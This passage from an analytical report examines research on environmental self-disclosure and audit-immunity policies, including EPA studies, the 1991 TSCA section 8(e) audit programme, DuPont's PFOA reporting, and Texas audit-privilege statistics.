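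Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the comparison group. Stretesky compared disclosers with companies the EPA had caught, some of them through inspections. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 violators disclose and the EPA catches 50. The EPA then doubles its inspections, and the numbers rise to 20 disclosing and 100 caught. Disclosures have doubled, but there is still one discloser for every five companies caught, so Stretesky's method would show no effect. Short and Toffel looked at whether a facility disclosed at all, so their method would show that more inspections led to more disclosures.

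The two studies also measured inspections differently. Stretesky averaged them over all of a company's facilities, while Short and Toffel looked at individual facilities. If a company owns 50 plants and discloses a violation at the only one inspectors visited, that inspection barely changes Stretesky's average.

Inspections and disclosures might coincide in their data simply because both are common at facilities that often break the rules. Inspectors go where they expect violations, and only facilities with violations have anything to disclose. Stretesky's study avoids this problem because every company in its sample had broken a rule.

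Two other studies support Short and Toffel. Stretesky himself, with Gabriel (2005), compared companies that disclosed Clean Air Act violations with companies whose violations were detected. According to Toffel and Short's summary, companies in industries and regions with many inspections were more likely to disclose. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) matched the EPA's list of facilities that disclosed in 2001 against its records of about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous-waste rules, and found 325 in both. Facilities that inspectors had not inspected for five years were less likely to disclose, and those with a history of frequent inspections were more likely to. Stafford's study can't fully separate the effect of inspections from that of violations either. Still, enforcement pressure probably increases disclosure, and Stretesky's contrary result is only weak evidence because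 of how he chose his comparison group.

### Immunity laws and privilege laws

State laws offer a rough test of which protections lead firms to disclose. *Turning Themselves In* reports some evidence that state immunity laws increased disclosures to the EPA and no evidence that audit privileges did. Stafford likewise found that an immunity law roughly doubled a typical hazardous-waste facility's chance of making a disclosure, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000 a year, while a privilege had no detectable effect. Among the 35,000 largest waste generators, the estimated effect of immunity was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

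We would expect this from the condition for disclosure in the first section, since a privilege gives the firm no reason to tell the regulator what its audit found.

The number of facilities makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most states that passed one kind of law passed both, as Texas did. Estimates of each law's separate effect therefore depend heavily on the few states that passed only one or passed the two in different years. Anything else unusual about those states could be distorting the results.

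A privilege might still lead firms to look for problems and fix them quietly. In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) studied whether about 9,500 large waste generators and waste-management sites broke hazardous-waste rules from 1992 to 2001, regardless of whether they disclosed anything. Because inspectors can only record violations at sites they visit, she estimated the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together. A typical facility with no audit law in force had a 30% chance of an inspection and a 21% chance of a violation. The table shows her estimates of how each law changed these chances, in percentage points.

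| Law in force | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Audit Policy | +1 | −3 |
| State audit privilege | −3 | −3 |
| State immunity | +4 | +1 |
| State self-policing law | −10 | −4 |

The self-policing laws in the last row reduce penalties for firms that disclose violations, generally without requiring an audit first. Stafford's 2007 study found that these laws were also associated with more disclosures.

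Violations fell under a privilege even though inspections became less frequent. Stafford suggests that firms with protected audit reports audited more and corrected problems before they became violations. But a privilege could also keep audit reports away from inspectors, who would then detect fewer of the violations that exist. Her data contain only detected violations, so they can't show which explanation is right. The one-point increase under immunity is weak evidence of harm. Stafford marks the underlying coefficient as significant, but it is only about one and a half times its standard error, which is normally too small for that.

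Despite the fall of three points under the federal policy, the policy's main effect on violations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only two of the EPA's ten regions showed a significant effect. Violations increased in the region that includes Colorado and Utah, and decreased in the one that includes California and Arizona. The federal policy also began everywhere at once, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other national changes in the mid-1990s. Stafford concludes that there is little basis for arguing that the federal and state policies reduced compliance. This somewhat eases Dana's worry that firms will take less care if they can count on forgiveness, but it doesn't show that the Audit Policy made them take more care.

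### How inspectors treated facilities that disclosed

Stafford also tested whether disclosure makes an inspection less likely, a question Pfaff and Sanchirico had left open. She looked at which facilities were inspected in 2002, the year after the disclosures in her data.

Facilities that disclose tend to be the ones that inspectors visit most, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Stafford therefore jointly estimated the firm's decision to disclose and the regulator's decision to inspect. To separate the two, she used state immunity laws, on the assumption that they affect disclosure but don't directly affect inspections. Her estimates for a typical facility in each group were as follows.

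| | All facilities | No detected violation, 1997–2001 | At least one detected violation, 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facilities | 630,862 | 601,702 | 29,160 |
| Chance of disclosing in 2001 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.22% |
| Chance of inspection in 2002 if it did not disclose | 1.87% | 1.57% | 15.33% |
| Chance of inspection in 2002 if it disclosed | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.08% |

Across all the facilities, a disclosure cut the chance of an inspection the next year by four-fifths on average. The absolute drop was larger for facilities with poor records, because they were inspected far more often to begin with.

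These figures come from only 325 disclosers, so we can be more confident in the direction of the effect than in its exact size. Among the largest waste generators, the estimated effect was similar but significant only at the 10% level. The use of immunity laws is also open to question, because Stafford's 2005 study had found more inspections in states with immunity. She found no significant link between immunity and inspections in the later data, and any link would probably have made the reduction after disclosure look smaller than it was.

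Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied a similar question about air pollution, using records of Clean Air Act inspections from 1991 to 2003. They too found that regulators inspected disclosers less, but only if they already had clean records. They found no evidence of a reduction for facilities with poor records, the group for which Stafford had found the largest reduction. The two studies cover different laws and periods, which may explain some of the difference.

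A clean record is also hard to interpret. Inspectors had not visited 89% of the facilities in Stafford's data in five years, so most facilities without a detected violation had not been inspected in that time.

EPA staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others.

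If disclosure leads to fewer inspections, a firm can exploit this. Stafford explained how in a model that builds on Harrington's work, in which the regulator keeps a target list of suspect facilities and inspects them more often than the rest. She added a distinction between accidental violations, such as a spill that the firm discovers only if it audits, and deliberate ones, such as not treating waste to save money. The firm can't get a reduced penalty for disclosing deliberate violations. A facility that discloses an accident has some chance of leaving the target list.

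An honest facility on the list can earn back the regulator's trust by auditing itself and disclosing what it finds. But a dishonest one can audit, report a small spill, leave the list and go on dumping its waste with less risk of an inspection. Stafford (2008) analyzed both cases and concluded that self-policing can reinforce deliberate compliance, but that under reasonable conditions it can also replace it and harm the environment. Her 2007 results show that facilities had an incentive to use disclosure this way, but not that any did. She also pointed out that so few facilities disclosed, and so many went uninspected, that a few "enforcement holidays" would make little difference overall.

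### Whether disclosers had fewer accidents

The reduction in inspections would do no harm if the firms that disclosed really were safer. Toffel and Short used signalling theory to examine this. A regulator can't see how well a firm manages itself, so it needs a visible act that is much harder for badly run firms than for well-run ones. Joining most voluntary programmes is too easy to separate the two. The EPA's WasteWise programme, for example, required only a brief online registration. Using the Audit Policy is harder, because the firm must run an auditing system and admit to the regulator that it broke the law.

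How much a disclosure reveals about a firm depends on what the firm admits. Pfaff and Sanchirico had found that most disclosed violations were minor, and even a badly run firm can admit to a missing form at little risk. It was therefore unclear whether disclosure would be a reliable signal, so Toffel and Short tested it.

Their 2007 draft measured later compliance with the Clean Air Act and found that disclosers' records improved. But a firm's record can improve because inspectors visit less often or go easier on a firm that has been frank with them. The 2008 version therefore looked at sudden releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks or spills during filling. These accidents happen whether or not an inspector visits, and audits could plausibly prevent them. A New Jersey regulator gave the example of the bank of earth that must surround a storage tank and be large enough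 to hold its contents if the tank bursts. An auditor who checks the bank may prevent a spill from spreading.

After disclosing, facilities had fewer such releases on average. As with inspections, the evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but the others showed no sign of improvement. The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports that disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and concludes that the lighter enforcement they received was warranted.

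The release figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which facilities report their own emissions, so a careless or dishonest facility could look cleaner than it was. For disclosers, though, the figures may understate the improvement. Many had disclosed that they had failed to file this kind of form, and a facility that starts filing properly will seem to release more than before.

### The selection problem

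Firms choose whether to disclose, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that affect their accident rate. The companies that disclosed in Stretesky's study were larger than those the EPA caught, and more of them were publicly owned. Large companies can employ compliance staff who would find and fix problems under any policy. The Audit Policy also excludes repeat violations, which adds to the difference between the two groups.

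Comparing a facility before and after it discloses a violation controls for traits that stay constant, such as the type of plant, but not for changes that happen around the time of the disclosure. For example, a factory might hire a new environmental manager in 1999 who starts regular audits, replaces two old tanks and discloses that the factory had never filed its chemical inventory. If spills then fell in 2000 because of the audits and new tanks, the disclosure would have come just before the improvement without contributing to it, and the factory might have improved just as much without the Audit Policy.

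In Stafford's data, facilities with a detected violation in the previous five years were many times more likely to disclose than those without one, so we can't assume that disclosers were the best-behaved firms to begin with. The difference may reflect where inspectors go more than how well the facilities are run.

Selection matters less to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors than to a legislator deciding whether to create an immunity scheme. If disclosers with clean records have fewer accidents, the regulator can safely inspect them less often, whether the policy made them safer or they would have improved anyway. The legislator needs to know what the scheme would change. If disclosure mostly identifies firms that were already improving, immunity might help the regulator find them without preventing any accidents at their plants.

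### What a regulator can learn from a disclosure

There is reasonably good evidence that disclosure signals good management at facilities with clean records under the Clean Air Act. Toffel and Short found no evidence of this for facilities with poor records. The signal might also weaken if regulators relied on it openly. Stafford suggests that the EPA tell firms that disclosure usually leads to fewer inspections, to attract facilities that inspectors now ignore, but she expects this could also bring more disclosures made only to keep inspectors away.

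A disclosure can be an excellent sign that a company can be trusted while containing no useful information about hazards. If a factory reports a missing notice about battery acid and then has fewer spills, the regulator was right to trust it, but neither the regulator nor other factories have learned about any dangerous equipment. By contrast, a badly run plant that discloses a cracked tank gives the regulator little reason to trust its management, but the report is still useful, especially if other plants use the same type of tank.

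Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections can reduce what the regulator knows. On Stafford's figures, if 100 typical facilities with poor records disclose, inspectors will make about 15 fewer visits to them the next year. Inspectors in her data found violations at about a third of the facilities they visited, so the regulator would miss violations at around five facilities. It would still be better off if some of the 100 disclosures revealed serious violations, but not if they were all about missing forms and one of the missed violations was a leak. The loss is smaller if inspectors use the time they save to visit other sites.

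Her data also suggest that most facilities with violations didn't disclose them. Inspectors visited about 3% of the hazardous-waste facilities in 2001, choosing those where they expected trouble. Even if violations were only a tenth as common at the facilities they didn't visit, about 20,000 of those facilities would have had one. That year, 325 facilities disclosed a violation.

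## The EPA's 1991 audit programme for unreported chemical risks

Four years before it issued the Audit Policy, the EPA ran a one-time programme that asked chemical companies for evidence that their products might be dangerous. Companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should already have reported paid a fixed penalty for each one, up to a total of $1 million per company. About 125 companies registered and sent in thousands of studies. DuPont was among them, but the EPA learned of some of DuPont's most important data from a lawyer who was suing the company.

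### The duty to report and why studies went unreported

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, evidence had accumulated that the asbestos industry had kept the health effects of asbestos secret. Nobody had reported large releases of the pesticide kepone into the Chesapeake Bay until the pesticide had severely damaged aquatic life. Section 8(e) of the Act therefore requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk to health or the environment.

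According to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a lawyers' handbook from 1994, the EPA took "immediately" to mean within 15 working days. The information can be old. If a toxicologist clearing out files finds a memo from before 1976 about severe health effects from a company chemical, the company may have to report it now.

The evidence doesn't need to be conclusive. The EPA considers how serious the effect is and how likely people are to be exposed, and the more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure it wants. A company should report tumours or birth defects in laboratory animals even if it believes nobody comes into contact with the chemical.

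In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the EPA explained that recent enforcement cases had shown companies weighing all the evidence on a chemical and wrongly discounting worrying results. For example, if a chemical caused deformities in newborn rats, but only at doses that also made the mothers ill, a company's scientists might blame the mothers' illness and not report the study. The EPA wanted to see such studies anyway.

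Companies complained that the EPA had changed its interpretation, which the EPA denied. They also said that its high penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies. The second complaint was plausible. The maximum penalty was then $25,000 per day of violation, so reporting one study a year late could in theory cost a company more than $9 million.

### How the programme worked

The EPA announced the Compliance Audit Program on 1 February 1991. A company that wanted to take part had to do the following:

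1. Sign an agreement by a deadline, promising to audit its files. This was a registration and disclosed nothing.
2. Search for old studies and use the EPA's 1978 policy statement to decide which ones it should have reported.
3. Send those studies to the EPA, each with a letter identifying the chemical and summarising the harmful effects.
4. List them in a final report, which a company official had to certify as true, accurate and complete.
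5. Pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total.

In return, the EPA gave up all other civil and administrative claims under section 8(e) over the studies the company submitted. It could still impose its ordinary penalties for any reportable study the company left out, and it warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join. The agreement did not prevent private lawsuits. Companies could ask the EPA to keep information confidential, including the name of the chemical, but they had to justify each request.

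The EPA softened these terms in April, after companies wrote to it. The original agreement had treated every submission as a violation. Under the modified agreement, *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), a company neither admitted nor denied having broken the law, and all its submissions together would count as one prior violation if it broke the rule again.

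The agency also extended the deadlines, partly because companies still didn't know what to report. It moved the registration deadline from 2 May to 1 July 1991, and the deadline for toxicity studies from October 1991 to October 1992. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, asked about difficult cases, and the EPA convened a panel of its scientists to review them. Registrants sent more questions in December 1991 and received answers in April 1992.

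The rules for reporting pollution were even harder to settle. The EPA withdrew the parts of its 1978 statement that covered widespread contamination and emergency releases, and postponed the half of the audit that dealt with them until it had written new guidance. In 1994 it was still considering comments on a draft.

### What companies submitted

The *Practitioner's Guide* puts the totals at about 125 registrants and "thousands" of studies. According to a book critical of the industry, summarised in Beyond Pesticides' *Unreasonable Risk*, companies produced more than 10,000 studies after the EPA offered them "amnesty from large fines". If both sources are right, the average was more than 80 studies per company. By comparison, Pfaff and Sanchirico's Audit Policy cases contained about 3,400 violations, mostly missing notices.

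Failing to submit a study is also a paperwork violation, but if the study reports tumours in rats, the regulator learns about a possible hazard as soon as the company files it.

None of these accounts gives the total companies paid. Ten thousand studies at $6,000 each would come to $60 million, but the cap reduced the bill for the largest contributors, several of which paid the full $1 million.

The cap also gave large companies a reason to submit too many studies. A company that submitted only animal studies reached the cap with its 167th. After that, submitting another study cost only the copying and the cover letter, while omitting it risked an ordinary penalty. A cautious lawyer would have advised including every doubtful result. The April change strengthened this incentive because 500 submissions, like five, would now count as a single prior violation.

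The EPA wrote that it did not want companies to treat a "data dump" as their best course of action. Its fixed penalty per study discouraged this somewhat, at least among smaller companies. A company with ten doubtful studies had to decide whether being certain it had complied was worth $60,000. Full immunity would have removed that reason to hold back.

It is hard to say how much of the material was defensive. The EPA's status reports had sometimes commented on whether earlier submissions really needed reporting, but the agency produced them only until 1991. Some over-reporting was probably acceptable, since the EPA had asked companies to stop discounting worrying results on their own judgement. A study that looks unimportant to the company holding it may matter when another company has found the same effect.

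### Whether the studies led to action

There is no good count of how many of these studies led to regulation, and a low number would not prove that they were trivial, because the EPA had great difficulty restricting any chemical already on the market. In 1989 it banned almost all uses of asbestos, but a court overturned the rule. Four former EPA officials recall in *Toxic Substances*, a history of the programme (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), that the agency's leaders concluded that the analysis the court demanded might prevent them from regulating existing chemicals at all. Congress's auditors at the GAO reported in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that the law's standards were so high that they had usually discouraged the EPA from using its powers to limit chemicals.

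A report can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a ban. Auer and colleagues write that the EPA received more than 20,000 substantial-risk submissions between 1977 and 2016, and used them to publicise new concerns and to choose chemicals for further assessment or testing. If the figure of 10,000 studies is right, the audit programme may account for a large part of those submissions, although one submission can contain several studies.

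Regulators also have to read the reports, and a scheme that attracts thousands of marginal studies can delay the reading of an urgent one. The EPA has since acknowledged that a backlog of section 8(e) submissions grew over four years, and that it had to assemble a team to clear it. The team reviewed more than 3,000 submissions.

### What DuPont reported and what it withheld

DuPont took part in the audit programme. When the EPA later settled a case against the company, the agency's head of enforcement, Granta Nakayama, listed DuPont's earlier violations. These included section 8(e) violations that a consent order of 3 October 1996 had resolved under the programme (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*).

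The later case was mainly about PFOA, a chemical DuPont had used since 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia for Teflon products. PFOA stays in the human body for years. In March 1981 3M, which supplied the PFOA, warned DuPont that researchers had seen eye damage in newborn rats, a result that later studies could not reproduce. DuPont recorded PFOA levels in the blood of eight pregnant employees. One had 0.078 parts per million, and her baby's umbilical cord blood had 0.055, which showed that the chemical had crossed the placenta.

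The following table shows how this and other information reached the EPA.

| Information | Date of the data | How it reached the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA crosses the placenta in rats | By March 1982 | DuPont reported it in March 1982 |
| PFOA crosses the placenta in humans | 1981 | The lawyer Robert Bilott sent it in March 2001 |
| PFOA in drinking water near the plant | 1984–1991 | Bilott sent it in March 2001 |
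| PFOA in the blood of twelve residents | 2004 | Bilott sent it in September 2004 |
| PFOA in the blood of ten more residents | 2002 | DuPont sent it in December 2004, during the EPA's case |
| Three rat inhalation studies of related chemicals | 1997 | DuPont sent them in December 2004 or January 2005, during the EPA's case |

The documents Bilott sent in 2001 came from a class action over contaminated drinking water. DuPont itself supplied the information in the last two rows, but only after the EPA had filed complaints against it. The inhalation studies were in 41 boxes of material, most of which the agency already had.

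The price of disclosure can hardly explain why DuPont didn't report the 1981 blood results in the audit. Reporting them would have cost at most $15,000, or nothing extra if DuPont had already reached the cap. DuPont later maintained that the results merely confirmed the rat data and did not establish a substantial risk. If its auditors thought the same in 1991, they would have classified the document as not reportable, and the EPA would never have seen it. The programme relied on companies to decide what to report, although their poor judgement about this was one of the reasons for creating it. Fear of lawsuits is another possible explanation, but Nakayama's memorandum contains no evidence about motives.

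Another weakness of the programme was that companies judged for themselves what they had to report. In May 1991, two samples of home tap water taken near DuPont's plant contained 3.8 parts per billion of PFOA. In June, while companies were still registering for the programme, DuPont adopted an internal safety guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in drinking water. Another sample, taken in August, contained 3.9. DuPont considered whether it had to report the contamination and decided that it didn't.

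When the EPA took this to an administrative judge, DuPont argued that the audit programme had waived enforcement for all reporting of environmental contamination. The judge admitted to "having great difficulty making sense" of the agreement and its addenda. The EPA feared that it would recover nothing, and agreed to calculate the water penalty only for 1992 to 1996. A programme meant to reward disclosure therefore helped to shield DuPont from penalties for data it had not disclosed, because the EPA had postponed the pollution half of the audit and never made clear what companies had to report in the meantime.

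The EPA calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for the withheld blood results alone, based on daily penalties over nearly twenty years. It settled all eight counts in December 2005 for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on research and school chemistry projects. The settlement was lower partly because a five-year limit on bringing such cases might have ruled out most of the penalty.

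The settlement was still the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained. The previous record under section 8(e) was the $1 million that several companies had paid under the audit programme. In 1991, companies were therefore paying to avoid penalties that the EPA had threatened but never collected on that scale.

Nakayama also reported that industry submitted significantly more section 8(e) reports and other useful information after the EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. The memorandum gives no figures, and Nakayama was defending the settlement, but the claim is consistent with Short and Toffel's finding that enforcement prompts firms to disclose violations.

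### How 3M's chemical came to the EPA's attention

The EPA learned of the risks of PFOS, a related chemical that 3M made for uses such as stain repellents, in a different way. Auer and colleagues report that the agency learned of them from substantial-risk notices in the late 1990s, after new studies had found serious effects in animals and traces of PFOS in people and wildlife around the world. In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making certain fluorinated chemicals, and the EPA then strictly limited the use of some 270 chemicals related to PFOS.

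This is probably the best example of section 8(e) working as Congress intended. It is weak evidence for audits, because a search of old files in 1992 could not have found studies that nobody had yet done. The manufacturer withdrew the chemical voluntarily, which shows that a report can have large consequences even when the regulator's formal powers are weak.

3M still finds the reporting rules confusing. In comments to the EPA, it called many parts of the guidance ambiguous and asked for a single up-to-date version. The EPA agreed that its 2003 guidance was due for an update and aimed to publish a draft in 2026.

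### Why a fixed price could work here

The 1991 programme had several advantages over the Audit Policy. Companies already had to report the studies, so their liability grew each day they withheld one. The EPA also knew roughly what was missing and where to find it. A toxicology department could search its filing cabinets without installing monitors at thousands of valves. There was usually nothing to repair, which removed one of the largest costs of disclosing an illegal emission, though companies could still be sued.

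The deadline gave companies a reason to act, and Dana's worry that firms will count on forgiveness applies less to a one-time offer. The EPA weakened the deadline by extending it, although companies could fairly say they were still waiting for instructions.

With a cap on penalties, a company knows the most it could owe before it starts looking. That may matter more than a full waiver to a manager who has no idea what is in the files. The company still pays something, unlike under full immunity, but the amount has little to do with the harm. A firm that had hidden a study for ten years paid the same $6,000 as one that had missed the deadline by a month.

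The EPA later used capped penalties elsewhere. After it charged Hewlett-Packard in 1998 with violating several sections of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the company agreed to audit its other facilities and pay a set penalty for each type of violation, up to $600,000 in total. According to the EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, the company paid the full $600,000. This audit was less voluntary than the ones in 1991 because the EPA had already charged the company with violations.

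A campaign on nitrate compounds offers better evidence of results. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities for missing reports on toxic releases, and paid just over $1.4 million in total, or about $2,400 each. The EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* credits the whole campaign, which also used other enforcement tools, with raising the nitrate reporting rate from 60% to 98%. Missing forms are cheap to correct, but the EPA could measure the improvement because it had an estimate of how many reports it should have been receiving. It had no comparable figure for the toxicity studies in companies' files.

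## Texas: notices of audit and disclosures of violations

Texas firms have been able to register for audit immunity at any time since 1995, when the state passed its Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act, whereas the EPA's 1991 programme had a fixed registration deadline. A firm registers by notifying the state that it is about to audit itself, and pays no penalty for violations that it then finds, reports and corrects. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, counts these notices separately from the reports of violations, so its figures show how much the two numbers can differ.

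### What the Act protects

The Act combines an audit privilege with disclosure immunity. The privilege protects a firm's audit report in civil and administrative cases, but not in criminal ones. According to TCEQ's *A Guide to the Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2013), the report can include employee interviews, photographs, field notes and laboratory results, and state inspectors may not ask to see it. The privilege doesn't cover data that the law requires the firm to collect, or anything an inspector observes independently. A judge can order the release of any part of a report that shows a violation the firm did not promptly try to correct.

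The immunity cancels civil and administrative penalties, but TCEQ can still order the firm to fix the problem. The main conditions, such as disclosing promptly and before the regulator finds the violation, resemble those of the EPA's Audit Policy. The Act excludes intentional, knowing or reckless violations, and those that caused injury or substantial harm off site, or an imminent and substantial risk of either. It also excludes firms that repeatedly commit significant violations and do not try to comply.

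Texas is more generous than the EPA about the economic benefit, the money a firm saved by breaking the law. It withholds immunity only if the benefit is substantial and gives the firm "a clear advantage over its business competitors". The hypothetical plant that saved $300,000 by putting off buying a scrubber would owe the EPA that sum, but it might owe Texas nothing. The Act binds only the state, so the EPA could still pursue the plant under federal law.

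### One firm's audit, from notice to repair

Suppose a company wants to audit a natural-gas compressor station, starting on 17 May 2023. It first sends TCEQ a *notice of audit*, a letter that identifies the station, the starting time and the scope of the audit, such as compliance with the station's air permit. If the company starts the audit before sending the letter, it can lose its immunity.

The company then has six months to finish the audit. *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (Eckhart and Torres, 2025), a presentation by two members of TCEQ's enforcement staff, gives the example of an audit that starts on 17 May and must end by 16 November. TCEQ can grant an extension if the company asks in time. Without an extension, a violation that the company discovers on 1 December gets no immunity.

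In July the auditors find that an engine is emitting more nitrogen oxides than the permit allows. The company must promptly send TCEQ a *disclosure of violation* by certified mail. The letter describes the violation, including when it began, which permit condition it breaches, and how the company will correct it.

The company also has to state definitely that a violation occurred. *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (De La Cruz, 2020), a talk by the manager of TCEQ's air enforcement section, lists reporting "issues" or "potential violations" as a common mistake, because TCEQ can't grant immunity for them. A company that is still unsure therefore can't get immunity by reporting its suspicion, but if it waits for more tests, an inspector may find the violation first. The date on the certified letter determines whether the company disclosed the violation before the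 inspector found it.

TCEQ usually allows up to six months for the repair, though De La Cruz said stopping an unauthorised release should not take that long. The company fixes the engine in September, tells TCEQ the date, and pays no penalty.

### Why a notice costs so little

A notice commits the firm to very little. One notice can cover many sites if it identifies each one. Notices are public, and TCEQ forwards them to the regional office, but TCEQ says it will not target a site for inspection because of a notice.

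Filing a notice, like disclosing a violation, also earns a firm points in TCEQ's compliance history ratings, which cover about 460,000 regulated entities. Sites rated "unsatisfactory" lose the advance warning that TCEQ typically gives before routine inspections. A notice may therefore benefit a firm that never reports a violation.

After giving notice, the firm can still decide to report nothing. TCEQ's *Annual Enforcement Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) says that participants must "fully disclose and resolve" the violations they find. But *Preparing For A Wave Of Citizen Suits In Texas* (Boyer, 2025), an article by a lawyer whose firm advises industry, says that the Act does not require disclosure even after a notice. The audited firm only gives up immunity for the violations it does not disclose. The guide supports Boyer's reading, because it presents disclosure as a condition of immunity.

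A notice therefore lets a firm claim immunity for anything it finds in the next six months, without obliging it to audit or to disclose what it finds. An owner that audits without a notice cannot claim immunity. Suppose a company has 500 well sites and might audit some of them this year. Its lawyer would probably advise listing all 500 on the notice. The company then audits 100 and finds missing records at 20 and leaking tanks at three. It discloses the missing records but repairs the tanks without reporting the leaks, so the state has only 500 registrations and 20 disclosures.

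The Act makes such quiet repairs less legally risky for the company. If the company fixes the tanks promptly, the privilege keeps the audit report from neighbours who sue, whereas a disclosure is public.

The typical penalty is also too small to outweigh much risk of a lawsuit. Firms had to pay $9.5 million under 1,083 administrative orders in fiscal year 2024, or about $8,800 per order (TCEQ, 2024). Avoiding a penalty of that size is a good reason to report a missing record, but not to publicise a leak that could lead to a claim for damages. Penalties can be much larger, since the legal maximum for most violations is $25,000 a day.

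### How many notices led to disclosures

The counts for fiscal year 2013 come from Babyak (2022), *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act*, another TCEQ presentation, and those for 2014 to 2020 come from De La Cruz. The last column shows the number of disclosures per notice each year. Texas's fiscal year ends on 31 August.

| Fiscal year | Notices of audit | Disclosures of violations | Disclosures per notice |
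|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,271 | 655 | 0.52 |
| 2014 | 1,256 | 548 | 0.44 |
| 2015 | 966 | 895 | 0.93 |
| 2016 | 2,724 | 1,191 | 0.44 |
| 2017 | 2,142 | 2,131 | 0.99 |
| 2018 | 1,330 | 1,339 | 1.01 |
| 2019 | 2,421 | 839 | 0.35 |
| 2020 | 2,439 | 1,875 | 0.77 |
| Total | 14,549 | 9,473 | 0.65 |

TCEQ had received 994 notices and 467 disclosures by 28 February 2019, halfway through that fiscal year. In the second half, it received another 1,427 notices but only 372 more disclosures.

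Some of the variation comes from timing, because a firm that files a notice in July may not disclose anything until the next fiscal year. Notices surged in 2016, and disclosures surged in 2017. If we instead divide each year's disclosures by the previous year's notices, using the 1,108 disclosures of 2021 for the last pair, the ratio ranges from 0.43 to 1.23 and averages 0.68. Both methods give about two disclosures for every three notices.

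The two-thirds ratio of disclosures to notices isn't the share of audits that found violations, because one audit can produce many disclosures. De La Cruz advised firms to send several during an audit instead of saving everything for the end. For example, 100 notices and 65 disclosures could mean that 65 sites reported once each or that five sites reported 13 times each. A single disclosure can also list many violations. Since 2013, prospective buyers of a facility have been able to audit it without filing a notice, so some disclosures have no matching notice.

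It is also unclear what TCEQ counts as one notice. The agency attributes the increase in notices in fiscal year 2024 to two companies that each listed more than 500 sites. Two letters could hardly have caused a noticeable increase, so TCEQ was apparently counting each site as a notice, at least that year. More than 1,000 of that year's notices would then reflect the decisions of two companies.

The ratio does show that many notices led to no disclosure. Even if each disclosure in 2019 came from a different notice filed that year, about two-thirds of the year's notices had no disclosure by the end of it. Some of the firms that filed those notices may have disclosed violations in 2020, and TCEQ's counts can't show why the others disclosed none.

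Some evidence also suggests that notices lead to real audits. According to TCEQ, about 80% of the increase in notices in fiscal year 2022 came from the oil and gas industry, particularly in the Permian Basin, the large oil field in west Texas. Disclosures then rose from 1,269 in 2022 to 1,888 in 2023, according to figures from Mills-Jurach, a senior official in TCEQ's compliance office. TCEQ attributes this rise, and a similar one in 2025, to the earlier notices. If firms filed notices only for the points, there would be no reason to expect disclosures to follow.

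Texas received 1,828 disclosures in fiscal year 2024, more than three times the 538 disclosures and audit agreements the EPA received nationwide the following year. The agencies may count filings differently, and Texas has an unusually large oil and gas industry. But Texas also offers a fuller waiver than the EPA, which may contribute to the difference, since Stafford and others found that state immunity laws increased disclosures to the EPA.

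### How serious the violations were

TCEQ does not state in its annual reports how serious the disclosed violations were, although it has a scale it could use. It grades the violations in its enforcement orders as major, moderate or minor, and about 70% of those in fiscal year 2025 were moderate. Grading disclosed violations the same way would show how many were major, but it would not fully separate paperwork violations from substantive ones, because the moderate category includes both a complete failure to keep records and a complete failure to monitor emissions.

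Indirect evidence suggests that the mix of violations disclosed to Texas differs from the mix disclosed to the EPA. TCEQ can grant immunity only under laws it has authority to enforce. Babyak's list of programmes outside that authority includes the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, the Toxics Release Inventory and the federal rules on spill-prevention plans. Violations of the Right-to-Know Act have dominated disclosures to the EPA since the 1990s, and all of GTE's violations fall under programmes on this list, so the Texas totals can't consist mostly of the same violations.

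Some Texas disclosures concern emissions rules. De La Cruz complained that firms often cite entire federal air standards, including those for oil and gas production and for stationary engines, instead of the specific provision they violated. He also discussed cases where a firm must install pollution controls or obtain a permit to correct a violation, which is more than filing a missing form. But air standards also require firms to keep records and submit reports, so a disclosure under one of them may still be about paperwork.

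The rise in filings after 2013 came mainly from oil and gas sites and from "aggregate production operations", such as quarries. A quarry operator may have a strong reason to disclose a paperwork violation, because Texas bases the penalty for failing to register a quarry on the number of years it operated unregistered. TCEQ's totals don't show how many disclosures were of this kind.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected that firms didn't disclose emissions violations because the EPA would still collect the economic benefit firms had gained from them. Texas usually doesn't collect that benefit, so if they were right, emissions violations should make up a larger share of disclosures to Texas than of disclosures to the EPA. The disclosures are public, so researchers could test this by sorting a sample by type of violation.

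#### Buyers of facilities

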